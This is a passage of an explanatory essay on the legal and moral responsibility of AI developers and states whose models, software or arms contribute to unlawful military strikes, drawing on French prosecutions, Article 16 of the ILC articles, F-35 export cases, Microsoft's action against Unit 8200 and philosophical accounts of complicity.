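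In 2021 investigating judges in Paris charged both companies and several of their executives. The charge over Libya was complicity in torture, and the charge over Egypt was complicity in torture and enforced disappearances. The theory was that the companies had knowingly supplied the means the security services used to identify their victims. Under French law, an accomplice must have helped knowingly but need not have wanted the crime to happen.

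An appeal court later cancelled the charges against Nexa and its executives and made them assisted witnesses, a status French law gives suspects when the evidence is too weak to charge them. The charges against Amesys remained. By the end of 2024, thirteen years after the complaint, neither case had reached trial. This suggests that French law allows such a prosecution in principle, but that it is hard to connect a particular sale to a particular torture session.

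An AI developer's records might make that connection easier to prove. A model in the cloud can leave a log of every question and answer, whereas a supplier learns little from a surveillance system that a customer runs on its own equipment. Anthropic could not see such exchanges with Claude Gov, but OpenAI's cleared staff may be able to see those with its models. French prosecutors would still need jurisdiction, which they could most easily claim if a victim was French or if a French office had supplied the help. They would have no practical way to seize records from a classified American network.

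The table compares the forums for a developer whose model had helped with an unlawful strike.

| Forum | Possible defendant | Mental element | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| US court, Alien Tort Statute | Company or staff | Never settled: knowledge or purpose | No new claims since *Cisco* |
| US court, Antiterrorism Act | Company or staff | General awareness and knowing help | A designated terrorist group must be behind the attack |
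| US court, state or foreign law | Company or staff | Ranges from "should have known" to intent | Political question doctrine, combat immunity and secrecy |
| US prosecution, War Crimes Act | Company or staff | Intent that the crime succeed | The Justice Department would have to accuse American officers |
| International Criminal Court | Individuals only | Purpose, or knowledge for group crimes | Neither the United States nor Iran is a party |
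| French criminal court | Company or staff | Knowledge | A link to France, and proof tying the product to a crime |
| Swedish criminal court | Individuals, though the company can forfeit profits | Intent, including indifference to a known risk | A link to Sweden, and the length and cost of the case |

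## States that assist another state's wrongful act

A criminal court could not convict an officer for an honest mistake at Minab, but the officer's state could still have broken international humanitarian law, which requires an attacking state to do everything feasible to check what a target is. A state breaches this duty if its forces skip a check they could have made. Another state that helped may then share the responsibility.

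Suppose British analysts use an AI model to search satellite images for military buildings in Iran and send the results to the United States. One of the buildings identified as military is a school. Nobody checks a recent image, and American forces destroy the school. The United States would be responsible for the strike, and Britain might be responsible for helping.

### What Article 16 requires

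The rule on assisting another state's wrongful act is Article 16 of the *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), written by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. States never turned the articles into a treaty, but in 2007 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which decides disputes between states, accepted that Article 16 reflects customary law, which binds every state.

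A state is responsible under the article if it aids or assists another state in a wrongful act, knows the circumstances of that act, and would itself be breaking the law if it did the same thing.

The help can take almost any form. The Commission's commentary mentions Libya's 1986 complaint that Britain had let American aircraft use its bases to bomb Libya. Moynihan's Chatham House paper (2016) gives later examples, such as states that opened their airspace for the 2003 invasion of Iraq or allegedly assisted American drone strikes in Yemen and Pakistan. A list of buildings that a model had picked out would probably count as help too.

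Knowledge is harder to prove. Britain would have to know the facts that made the strike wrongful, for example that American officers were approving the target list without checking it. According to the commentary, a state that gives aid does not normally take on the risk that the recipient will misuse it.

The last condition means that a state is not responsible for helping another state break a rule that does not bind the helper. For example, Britain has joined the treaty that bans cluster bombs, but the United States has not. If the United States helped Britain drop them, Britain would break the treaty, but the United States would not be responsible under Article 16 for helping. The condition would not protect Britain in the school case, because both states have a duty to check their targets.

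The help must also have contributed significantly to the wrongful act, though it need not have been essential, according to the summary of the commentary in the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Article 16 Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*. Britain could not escape responsibility by showing that American analysts would have found the building anyway. But it might owe less, because an assisting state is responsible only for its own help. If the strike would clearly have happened without that help, the commentary does not require the assisting state to compensate for the strike itself.

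### Knowledge or intent

The text of Article 16 mentions only knowledge, but the commentary adds that the assisting state must have intended to facilitate the wrongful act. Lawyers disagree about whether intent is part of the rule, and the answer would decide most cases. A state that shares intelligence with an ally usually wants the ally to win the war but doesn't want it to destroy a school. Article 16 would rarely apply to such a state if intent is required, but if knowledge is enough, any state whose ally sometimes breaks international law risks being held responsible.

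Some lawyers take the middle position that a state intends a violation if it is practically certain that its help will be used for one. On this view, Britain would not intend a violation the first time it sent a list, but it would if it kept sending lists after learning that American forces had struck everything on the last ten without checking. This seems the best reading, since states rarely want a violation for its own sake. But the point is unsettled. The German scholars Nolte and Aust considered the rules "not sufficiently developed" to give clear answers in several prominent cases, and noted that such cases had created political dilemmas for close allies of the United States.

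### Serbia and the genocide at Srebrenica

The ICJ's main decision on assistance is *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007). Bosnia argued that Serbia was responsible for genocide by Bosnian Serb forces. The Court found that those forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica in July 1995, and then considered Serbia's role in three ways.

The court first found that the killings were not legally Serbia's own acts, because the Bosnian Serb forces were not completely dependent on Serbia and Serbia did not have effective control over the operation in which the killings took place.

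The ICJ next considered complicity, which the Genocide Convention prohibits and which the Court treated as much the same as assistance under Article 16. Serbia's support for the Bosnian Serbs included the help that General Perišić arranged. According to Greenawalt, the judges at Perišić's trial found that Bosnian Serb leaders knew their war depended on this support. But the ICJ held, by eleven votes to four, that Serbia was not complicit. An accomplice to genocide must at least know that the principal intends genocide. The Bosnian Serb commanders had decided to kill the men of Srebrenica only shortly before doing so, and Bosnia had not proved that the government in Belgrade knew of the decision while it was still giving help.

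Finally, the Court found by twelve votes to three that Serbia had broken its separate duty to prevent genocide. This duty begins when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. The state must then use whatever means it reasonably can, and the more influence it has over the killers, the more it must do. Bosnia could establish the breach without showing that Serbia's efforts would have averted the genocide, but it received no compensation because it could not show this.

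Only states have this duty to prevent, and it applies only to genocide. But the judgment shows how much depends on the question a court asks. Serbia avoided a finding of complicity because its knowledge was not proven, and that did not excuse its failure to use its influence. Likewise, a developer that cannot see what its customer is doing has a much weaker defense if it is judged on what it should have known and could have done.

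### Germany's exports to Israel

In March 2024 Nicaragua sued Germany at the ICJ, arguing that Germany was breaking the Genocide Convention and the Geneva Conventions by arming Israel during the war in Gaza. Nicaragua asked the Court to order Germany to stop its arms exports to Israel immediately.

On 30 April 2024, the Court refused by fifteen votes to one to issue an emergency order. Germany had explained that it checked each licence, and that the value of new licences had fallen from about €200 million in October 2023 to about €1 million in March 2024. Only four licences since the war began had covered weapons of war, one of them for 3,000 portable anti-tank weapons. The judges did not think these facts called for an emergency order, but they reminded all states of their duties when sending arms into a conflict and rejected Germany's request to throw the case out.

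In July 2024 the Court gave the two countries until July 2025 and July 2026 to file their main written arguments, so the April order did not decide whether Germany had assisted a wrongful act. The order does show that the amount and type of help mattered to the judges at an early stage. Germany was sending less equipment than before, most of it minor, and that was enough to avoid an emergency order.

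Nicaragua also faces a problem that would affect most claims about assistance. Since a 1954 case about gold looted from Rome, the ICJ has refused to decide a claim if it would first have to rule on the responsibility of a state that is not a party to the case, and Israel is not a party to Nicaragua's. Iran, for example, could not easily sue Britain for helping with an American strike, because the Court would have to judge the United States first.

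### Duties that apply before any wrong has happened

Two other sets of rules do not depend on proving that the assisting state intended anything.

In Common Article 1, which opens all four Geneva Conventions, states promise "to respect and to ensure respect for" the conventions. Everyone accepts that a state must control its own forces. The Red Cross and many scholars think the article also applies to other states' wars. On their reading, a state must do what it reasonably can to stop violations in those wars, and may not send weapons that it expects the recipient to use for violations. The United States rejects this reading. If the Red Cross is right, Britain would have to stop sending its lists once it expected American forces to misuse them, whatever it had hoped they would do.

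The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, is more specific. Article 6 forbids a transfer if the exporting state knows that the arms would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. Otherwise, Article 7 requires the state to assess the risk that the arms could be used for serious violations, and to refuse the export if the risk is overriding. European and British rules apply a simpler test, forbidding an export if there is a clear risk that the recipient might use the goods in a serious violation.

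The export tests avoid most of the difficulties of complicity because the decision comes before the goods leave. Nobody has to show that a particular strike was wrongful or that a particular part contributed to it. But the treaty covers only listed types of conventional weapon, their ammunition and their parts, so it applies to a fighter jet's components but not to a language model that finds the jet's targets. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. National control lists are broader and include some specially designed military software.

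### Britain's exemption for the F-35

The F-35 is a combat aircraft that the United States builds with seven partner countries, including Britain and the Netherlands. Israel has bought F-35s and used them over Gaza. Spare parts go into a shared pool that supplies every country flying the aircraft, so a British part may end up in an Israeli jet without anyone in Britain sending it there.

On 2 September 2024 the British government suspended around 30 of its 350 arms export licences to Israel. It had concluded that Israel was not committed to complying with international humanitarian law and there was a clear risk that military exports might be used in serious violations. But it exempted the F-35 pool. According to the American Society of International Law, the exemption covered components that nobody could identify as destined for Israel. The Defence Secretary had advised that a suspension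 would disrupt the whole F-35 programme, with "a profound impact on international peace and security".

Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, challenged the exemption in court. The High Court rejected the case in June 2025, and the Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal in November (*Al-Haq v SSBT*, 2025). Neither court decided whether the exemption complied with international law. The treaties are not part of British domestic law, so Al-Haq needed a domestic basis for its argument and relied on the government's published export criteria, which require respect for Britain's treaty obligations. The judges rejected this argument because the minister had set the criteria aside for the F-35, as the government had reserved the right to do through "specific measures as may be announced to Parliament".

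The arrangement closely resembles that of Anthropic, whose strict public policy also lets the company make exceptions for chosen government customers. In both cases, outsiders who want to hold the supplier to its published rules find that the rules allow the supplier to waive them.

The British courts also accepted the government's arguments about the effect of stopping supply. The High Court thought that the grave danger to people in Gaza "would not be removed by suspension" of British parts. This argument from replaceability would carry less weight under Article 16. The judges also accepted that Britain could not tell its partners where to send the parts. GDN Online's *Court rejects NGO’s challenge over F-35 parts to Israel* reported that they saw a "blunt choice" between the exemption and leaving the programme. The Court of Appeal went further and accepted that a minister could decide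 that the need to keep supplying the pool outweighed any risk of violations, however great, which would mean that no evidence about what the jets had done could change the decision.

Britain has since tightened its other restrictions. On 8 September 2026 the government declared Israel's occupation of Palestinian territory unlawful. A week later, the Middle East minister, Stephen Doughty, said in a written answer that Britain had suspended or rejected over 80 licences and would now refuse any export that materially contributed to the occupation (UK Parliament, *Israel*, 2026). A campaigner quoted in Common Dreams' *UK's New Israel Sanctions Haven't Actually Suspended Any Weapons Transfers* (2026) called the change a soundbite. The F-35 exemption remains. Prinsley's *UK almost triples its block on arms export licences to Israel* (2026) reports that Doughty said at a party conference that direct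 exports had stopped, but that withdrawing spares from the pool could endanger the whole programme.

The exemption may be defensible as policy, since British pilots rely on the same aircraft. But it is awkward on the question of complicity, because the government officially recorded the clear risk and then kept supplying the parts. If a court ever applied Article 16, that record would be good evidence of what Britain knew.

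### The Dutch ban and its limits

The Netherlands has a regional warehouse for F-35 parts at Woensdrecht, which used to send American components directly to Israel. After the war in Gaza began, the Dutch government reviewed the export licence and left it in place. Oxfam Novib, PAX and The Rights Forum sued. On 12 February 2024 the Court of Appeal in The Hague found a clear risk that Israel would use its F-35s in serious violations of international humanitarian law and ordered the exports to stop.

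The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2025) overturned that judgment on 3 October, but only because the lower court had assessed the risk itself instead of sending the question back to the minister. It gave the minister six weeks to reassess the risk. Dutch law, unlike British law, incorporates the export tests, so the minister had to apply them. In a letter published as Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2025), the Dutch government accepted that it could not weigh in its assessment the broader foreign policy interests that had decided the British case.

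In November 2025 the government kept Israel off the licence. It did so again after a second review in mid-May 2026 and promised another review within six months, according to 1848.nl's *Verslag Raad Buitenlandse Zaken Handel van 22 mei 2026* (2026). PAX's *Crucial victory* notes that no Dutch F-35 parts have gone directly to Israel since February 2024.

The Dutch ban covers only parts sent directly to Israel. In December 2025, in answers published in the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2025), Dutch ministers said that it did not cover parts sent to other F-35 partners, and that they did not think those partners had to keep the parts from Israel. Several years can pass between a part leaving the Netherlands and the finished jet reaching its user, so nobody knows when the part is exported where it will go. In such cases the Dutch assess the partner country that receives the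 part. Emily Thornberry, who chairs the British parliament's foreign affairs committee, described the policy differently in September 2026, when she urged Britain to copy the Dutch, who she said marked their boxes of parts as not for use in Israel.

The two countries therefore ended up with much the same policy, although one government won in court and the other lost. Both stopped the shipments that they could see going to Israel and continued to supply the shared programme. A developer that forbids autonomous weapons but allows target lists makes a similar division, because it withholds the most visible help and continues to provide the help its customer would find hardest to replace. The division is easier to defend for the F-35, because a part in the pool may well go to Norway, whereas a target list has only one purpose.

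The Dutch ruling also gives a minister who wants to keep exporting a reason not to review licences. The Supreme Court held that the minister may review a licence when circumstances change but does not have to. Once he does, he must apply the strict test and stop the exports if they fail it. A developer worried about complicity has a similar reason not to monitor its customers. The court's own adviser, the Procurator General, disagreed with the court and relied on Common Article 1 (Opinio Juris, *Dutch Supreme Court Orders Executive Branch to Reassess Export of F-35 Parts*, 2025).

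### States that share, host or license AI

A state can become an assisting state through AI in several ways, most obviously by sharing what a model has found. The British list of buildings is an example. An earlier case involved Noor Khan, whose father died in an American drone strike in Pakistan in 2011. Khan argued in the English courts that British intelligence officers who passed on people's locations for such strikes might be accomplices to murder. In 2014 the appeal judges refused to hear the claim, because deciding it would have required them to condemn the United States. Using a model to produce the locations would not change the legal question, but it could let a state share far more of them.

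It is less clear whether hosting another state's operations counts as assistance. The United States relays data for its drones through a base at Ramstein in Germany, and relatives of men killed in Yemen sued the German government for allowing it. In July 2025 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled against them. It accepted that Germany can have a duty to protect people abroad, but only if German state authority is sufficiently involved and there is a serious danger of systematic violations. The court found no such danger. A country that let an ally run a targeting model on a military base would probably face the same test.

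Commercial data centres raise a further difficulty, because a company provides the service rather than the state. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands and Ireland. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949 the ICJ held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states, so a government that learns of such a use may have to act even though a company provides the service.

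A state makes its own decision when it licenses an export. If a government approved the sale of a targeting system to an army it knew was attacking civilians, the approval would itself be assistance, even though a company built and sold the system. This matters to developers in practice because a government that fears responsibility can refuse the licence.

None of these rules would apply if an American developer helped the United States with an American strike, because Article 16 requires two states and only one would be involved.

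### When a company's conduct counts as the state's

A company cannot break Article 16, because the article binds only states. Under the Commission's articles, a company's conduct counts as the state's only in limited circumstances. The law may have given the company some governmental power, as when private guards run a prison, or the company may be acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. A state may also adopt a company's conduct as its own afterwards.

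Selling software under a government contract does not by itself make a company's conduct attributable to the state. In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the ICJ asked whether the state had effective control of the operation in which the wrong took place, and found that Serbia did not, even though it paid many of the officers. Anthropic decides which uses of Claude to permit, and the government's anger about that decision in 2026 is fairly good evidence that the government didn't control it. The case for attribution is much stronger when an engineer adjusts a model's filters during an operation because an officer tells him to.

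Attribution would also do little for a victim who wants to hold the company responsible, because it makes the state answer for what the company did. If the Pentagon told a developer's engineers to run a model for Israeli targeting, the engineers' work might count as American assistance to Israel, and the victim's claim would be against the United States.

Article 16 can still serve as an analogy for judging a company, and some of it fits well. A developer, like a state, can help with a war that is mostly lawful, and can know a good deal about its customer without wanting any violation. The condition that the act would be wrongful if the assisting state committed it fits less well, because a software company has no armed forces and owes few of the duties that bind an attacker.

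Britain and an AI company also differ in power, and not all the differences favour the company. Britain could find out what an ally did with its intelligence by asking its own diplomats and spies. Anthropic had no such means, and the government it displeased was able to blacklist it. But Britain feared that withdrawing from the F-35 programme would damage an alliance and its own air defences. A developer that refuses a contract mainly loses money, so it is harder for the developer to use Britain's excuse.

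The export tests seem a better model for developers than Article 16, because a developer, like a licensing official, has to decide before the event and with incomplete information. A developer could reasonably ask whether there is a clear risk that a customer would use the model in serious violations. Anthropic's and OpenAI's bans on autonomous weapons do not include this test, because they depend on how the customer fires a weapon and not on the customer's record.

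### Assurances and usage policies

States that export arms often ask the recipient for an end-use assurance, a written promise about how it will use the weapons and to whom it may pass them. A customer who accepts a company's usage policy makes much the same kind of promise.

| | End-use assurance | Usage policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who promises | The government that receives the weapons | The customer, which may be the same government's military |
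| Who checks | The exporting state, through embassy staff and intelligence agencies | The developer, if it can see the use at all |
| After a breach | The exporter can suspend weapons, spare parts and other aid | The developer can warn the customer, or limit or end access |
| Pressure on the supplier | Damage to an alliance | Loss of the contract, and possibly retaliation |

Neither kind of promise has been easy to verify. American inspectors who follow up on arms sales mostly check that the recipient still has the weapons and stores them safely, not which targets it has struck with them. Shared programmes are even harder to track. In November 2026 the Dutch government had to respond to a news report that China had obtained sensitive F-35 parts, according to 1848.nl's *Schriftelijke reactie op het nieuwsbericht ‘Problemen voor de F-35’* (2026).

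The response to a breach depends heavily on politics. In 1982 the United States stopped sending cluster bombs to Israel, which had used them in populated parts of Lebanon despite an agreement restricting their use, and the ban lasted six years. In 2024 the Biden administration required countries receiving American weapons to promise in writing that they would obey international humanitarian law. That May the administration reported that Israel had probably used American weapons in ways that broke the law, but it still judged Israel's promise credible, and most deliveries continued. President Trump cancelled the requirement in 2025.

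A developer that runs its model on its own servers can switch it off the same day a dispute with the buyer arises, whereas bombs that an arms exporter has already delivered will still work. OpenAI kept that ability in its Pentagon contract, but Anthropic had no such control over its classified work.

In September 2025 Microsoft used this power to cut the Israeli intelligence unit off from some storage and AI services, because Microsoft's terms forbid the mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft said that it had not looked at the customer's data and had acted on the Guardian's reporting and its own business records. It was able to enforce the customer's promise only after journalists discovered the breach.

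## Responsibility without legal liability

Microsoft cut off the Israeli intelligence unit to enforce its own terms, after protests by some of its employees. No court had ordered it to. People hold companies to standards that courts won't enforce, and blame them for harm even when the law doesn't require them to pay for it.

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously in 2011, are the main international statement of these expectations. They create no new obligations in international law, according to the text published by Shift, a business and human rights organisation. Some countries, such as France, have since passed laws that require large companies to follow parts of the principles.

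### Causing, contributing and being linked

Under the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, every company should respect human rights, even where governments fail to make it do so. In armed conflict, companies should also respect international humanitarian law. Ruggie (2016), who wrote the principles, explained in a letter that a company can be involved in harm in three ways, each with its own responsibility. The examples in the table are invented.

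| Relation | Example | What the company should do | Does it owe the victims a remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causing | A firm's guards beat protesters | Stop the harm | Yes |
| Contributing | A firm gives police the protesters' addresses, knowing that the police will beat them | Stop contributing, and use its leverage to reduce the remaining harm | Yes |
| Directly linked | Police use a firm's radios to organise the beatings, against the terms of sale | Use its leverage or try to gain some, and otherwise consider leaving | No, though it may help |

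Leverage means the ability to change the conduct of whoever is doing the harm. A company considering leaving should also ask whether its departure would hurt people.

To determine its responsibility, a company should carry out human rights due diligence, its process for finding, preventing and accounting for the harm its business is involved in. It should assess the risks before it signs a contract and again when circumstances change, act on what it finds, check whether the action worked, and report publicly. It should also consult the people it might harm. A developer would struggle to consult Iranian families about a classified targeting system, but the principles allow it to consult independent experts instead.

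These rules apply to software. In *Responsible business conduct in the arms sector*, the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights counts cloud services and other software used with weapons as part of the arms sector. It also rejects the common argument that a government's export approval makes a company's own due diligence unnecessary. Van Ho's (2026) draft guide for investors, *Business & Human Rights in the Arms Trade*, explicitly includes AI companies whose products help choose targets.

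The harm does not have to be a crime. Van Ho, a law professor, explains that it usually corresponds to a violation of human rights, and that the laws of war partly determine what violates those rights in wartime. If American forces failed to take feasible precautions at Minab, the deaths there would count as this kind of harm even if nobody had a guilty mind.

### A model inside another firm's targeting system

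The US military used Claude in Iran through Maven, which Palantir built. If Maven, with Claude's help, had put a building on a target list and American forces had unlawfully destroyed it, Anthropic would not have caused the harm, because the military decided on the strike and carried it out. But Anthropic would at least be directly linked to the harm, even with Palantir in between, because the principles treat a company's whole supply chain, including state customers, as business relationships.

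It is harder to say whether Anthropic would also have contributed. Van Ho treats the three relations as a continuum. The first factors are the company's power over the harm and its independence, meaning whether it can end the harm or its own involvement without anyone's permission. In close cases, Van Ho also considers how severe and predictable the harm was and what the company did to prevent it.

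Anthropic had little power over strikes it could not see, but it was free to refuse the contract. The harm would be severe and fairly predictable, since Anthropic itself considered the model too unreliable for autonomous weapons. To prevent harm, the company had two red lines and had warned its customer. Van Ho would expect more of an arms company, such as training for the customer, limits on supply that depend on the customer's record, a way to report suspected misuse, and contract terms that make misuse expensive.

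A developer that sold Palantir a standard model would probably be only linked to the harm, but one that adapted its model for targeting and kept supplying it after credible reports of unlawful strikes would be contributing to it. Anthropic seems to fall in between, because it built a special version of Claude for national security work. Palantir would be closer to contributing, because it designed the system in which officers choose targets. OpenAI runs its own filters, so it has more power than Anthropic had and less excuse for harm that the filters could have prevented. Google's reported duty to adjust its filters on request would count against it, and xAI has published too little to judge.

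Van Ho argues that a company should respond to any credible allegation without waiting for proof, and that its responsibility can grow over time if it does nothing.

Nobody has publicly shown even a direct link between Claude and the strike on the Minab school. The principles require a connection between the harm and the company's product or services, so it is not enough that a customer caused the harm. But a developer doing due diligence should have asked the military what the model had done there and whether the same mistake could happen again.

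Van Ho sets a demanding standard and cannot name one arms company that meets it, though the guide suggests Anthropic could become the leader in the field if its case against the Pentagon succeeded. A standard that no company meets is of limited use for comparing suppliers, but it does show what they could do better.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025, the Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, published a joint investigation of Unit 8200, Israel's main signals intelligence unit. According to Amnesty International, the unit had used Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store, replay and analyse millions of phone calls by civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. eWeek's *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry’s Azure Access After Surveillance Report* reports that the defence ministry intercepted the calls with its own equipment, kept them in a closed-off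 part of Azure and analysed the audio with AI.

In spring 2025, Microsoft reviewed its work for the Israeli military and said it had found no evidence that its products had harmed people in Gaza. On 15 August, Microsoft (2025) announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from a technical consultancy.

The company's president, Brad Smith, told employees the result on 25 September. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers had examined financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They found evidence for parts of the Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled specific subscriptions and their storage and AI services, but did not end its relationship with the ministry. Smith said Microsoft would continue its cybersecurity work for Israel, and Amnesty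 International noted that the company still supplied the ministry with other products, including for military purposes.

The decision took seven weeks, but the unit appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, according to the Guardian's report, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented. Microsoft therefore stopped its own help, but the surveillance probably continued.

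The review weakens one excuse AI developers might use, that they cannot read a customer's prompts, because Microsoft did not have to open the customer's files. Developers may still know how much the customer uses the model and what their own engineers have been asked to do. A classified network could hide some of this information, but Anthropic would still have its own emails.

Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance is also broader, because it protects civilians in any country, whereas the bans that Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated with the Pentagon protect Americans.

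Smith announced no remedy for the Palestinians whose calls the unit had stored. If Microsoft was only linked to the surveillance, the Guiding Principles do not require one. If its engineers knowingly helped build the system, Microsoft contributed to the harm and should help repair it.

### Three accounts of complicity

A company that contributes to harm has greater responsibilities under the Guiding Principles than one that is merely linked to it, but the Principles do not explain why contribution matters so much. Philosophers disagree about whether an accomplice must make any difference to the harm.

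Christopher Kutz, a philosopher of law at Berkeley, thinks that people can be complicit in a harm that would have happened without them. On his account, people are complicit when they intentionally do their part in what a group is doing together. Hundreds of Allied planes bombed Dresden in 1945, and every crew shares responsibility for the fire, even though the city would have burned much the same with one plane fewer. Kutz also applied the idea to the government lawyers who wrote memoranda defending brutal interrogation methods after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He considers the lawyers morally implicated, although many of the interrogations would probably have gone ahead without the memoranda and some may have happened before them.

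On this view, a developer that assigns engineers to a targeting programme is taking part in the war effort. It is less clear that the developer is taking part in an unlawful strike, because such a strike may fall outside what it and the military set out to do together.

In *Complicity and Causality* (2007), the Oxford legal philosopher Gardner disagrees with Kutz. He begins with the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn's remark that a lie may come to rule the world, but not through him. Gardner concludes that a wrong can't come through people who made no difference to it. Principals and accomplices both make a difference, but accomplices make theirs by affecting what the principal does.

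Help can make a difference in this sense without being necessary. Gardner (2008), in *Moore on Complicity and Causality*, argues that aid can contribute to a wrong that the principal would have committed anyway. A borrowed car contributes to a bank robbery even if the robber would otherwise have taken a taxi. Likewise, a model whose output officers ignored contributes nothing to a strike, but a model whose output they relied on contributes even if another model would have given them the same answer.

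Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin wrote *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) partly with aid workers in mind, who sometimes have to help a warlord to feed refugees. Lepora and Goodin object that Kutz confuses participating with contributing. Someone who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door contributes to the troop's project without joining the troop. In their view, an accomplice need not join in the wrong or want it. A person is complicit if they contribute voluntarily and know, or are at fault for not knowing, that they are contributing and that the act is wrong.

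This fits a software supplier better than Kutz's account does, because most suppliers do not share the purposes of a customer who commits a crime. It also treats complicity as a matter of degree. According to Lepora and Goodin, blame depends on how bad the wrong is, how responsible the accomplice is for contributing, how large the contribution is, and how far the accomplice shares the wrongdoer's purpose. A summary of the book, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives the formula as:

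CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

CB is the blameworthiness of the complicit act, RF the responsibility factor, BF the badness of the wrong, CF the contribution factor and SP the shared purpose. Responsibility depends on whether the help was voluntary and what the helper knew or should have known. Contribution depends, among other things, on how central the help was, how close it was to the wrong in the chain of events, whether anyone could reverse its effects, and whether the helper took part in the planning.

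Suppose a commander knowingly orders a strike on a school that a developer's model helped find. Badness and shared purpose are scored from 0 to 100, and responsibility and contribution from 0 to 1. The strike's badness is 100. The developer's responsibility is 0.5 because it signed the contract freely and had read credible reports about this commander, but not about this strike. Its contribution is 0.2 because several people handled the target after the model did. Its shared purpose is 0 because it did not want the school destroyed. The result is (0.5 × 100 × 0.2) + (0.5 × 0), or 10.

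The numbers are invented, and nobody could measure these things precisely, so the formula is useful mainly for its structure. Good intentions remove only the second term, so a developer that wanted no civilian to die can still be to blame. But if responsibility is zero, there is no blame. Oddly, the formula does not multiply shared purpose by badness, so sharing a shoplifter's purpose could add as much blame as sharing a murderer's, unless the score for shared purpose already reflects how bad the purpose is.

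### Blame without liability, and association without blame

A firm can be blameworthy without being liable partly because the moral standard for knowledge is lower. The International Criminal Court generally requires an accomplice to have acted with the purpose of helping, while Lepora and Goodin require only that the accomplice could and should have known, which limits the standard to what the accomplice could have found out. Anthropic could not have known about a particular secret strike, but it could have asked, before signing, to be told about civilian deaths afterwards.

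Unlike criminal complicity, moral complicity also does not depend on a guilty principal. In one of Lepora and Goodin's examples, Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman, and Jim complies. Jim's act is worse than Sam's, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acted under duress. An accomplice's blame depends on how bad the wrong was, not on how blameworthy the principal is. So if an officer had a good excuse for skipping a check that the attacking force owed the people in a building, the officer's innocence would not clear a developer that knew its model often misidentified schools.

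Courts also reject victims' claims for reasons unrelated to the company's conduct. In *Koohi*, the families of the passengers on the Iranian airliner lost because the law protects combat, and the judges did not need to find that the manufacturers had done their work well. It also seems reasonable to require less proof to think badly of someone than to send them to prison, because the consequence is milder.

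But blame still requires a contribution. *On complicity and compromise* (2017), a précis of the book by the same two writers, classes involvement that has no causal effect as something less than complicity. *Complicity and Moral Accountability* (Mellema 2016) also requires a contributing act, and distinguishes an accomplice from someone who is merely tainted by another person's wrong. The Guiding Principles mention that the public may regard a company as complicit because it seems to benefit from an abuse. This describes well how reputations suffer, but if seeming to benefit were enough for blame, a caterer at a military base would be to blame for the military's abuses.

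Association can turn into contribution if it encourages the wrongdoer. A well-known developer that publicly praises a campaign might make its commanders more confident that they can ignore complaints. Lepora and Goodin also count potential contributions, since people have to decide how to act before they know the outcome. In one of their examples, a back-up assassin is complicit even though the first assassin's shot kills the victim. A developer could therefore deserve some blame for supplying a model that was likely to help with unlawful strikes, even if officers had not used it for the strike in question. But there has to be a realistic way the help could have led to that wrong, so sharing a customer with the people who made the mistake at Minab is not enough.

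### A worse supplier would take over

The law does not accept replaceability as a complete defence, but it is a more serious argument in ethics. If a careful developer leaves and a careless one replaces it, more civilians may die. Gardner describes a captive whose kidnappers will torture a hundred people unless the captive tortures one, and sets out the case for torturing the one. A developer that stays to keep out a worse model could say it is making a much milder version of the same choice.

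The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". One version of the excuse is that one person's share of the harm is too small to matter. Glover imagines a hundred villagers about to eat lunch, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, but all of them go hungry. Glover concludes that tiny harms add up, so each bandit is responsible for the equivalent of a whole lunch. A developer therefore cannot excuse itself by saying that its model sorted only a small part of the intelligence.

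The excuse can also mean that somebody else would do the same thing. Glover took this version more seriously, but argued that people who rely on it tend to overlook the side effects of joining in, such as encouraging others. Those side effects matter here because each developer that accepts "any lawful use" makes it easier for the Pentagon to turn down the next one that asks for an exception.

Lepora and Goodin would still count a replaceable contribution, but as less central and so less blameworthy. Van Ho says more bluntly that others' conduct is no excuse, citing a mother's advice not to jump off a bridge just because friends do. That answers a developer's claim that others would do the same, but not the claim that others would do worse.

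A developer that makes the second claim needs evidence. Anthropic had limits that xAI is not known to have had. But in the Vals tests, three OpenAI models were more cautious about the Minab school than Claude Opus 5.5. The tests did not cover the military versions, but they are a reason not to assume that the company with the better-known red lines has the safer model.

### Influence from the inside

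Developers can also argue that a supplier has more influence than a critic. The United Nations principles partly support this argument, since under them companies should use their leverage before considering leaving. In its negotiations, OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every lab. Anthropic's refusal to drop its two exceptions also drew far more public attention to autonomous weapons than an outsider's letter would have.

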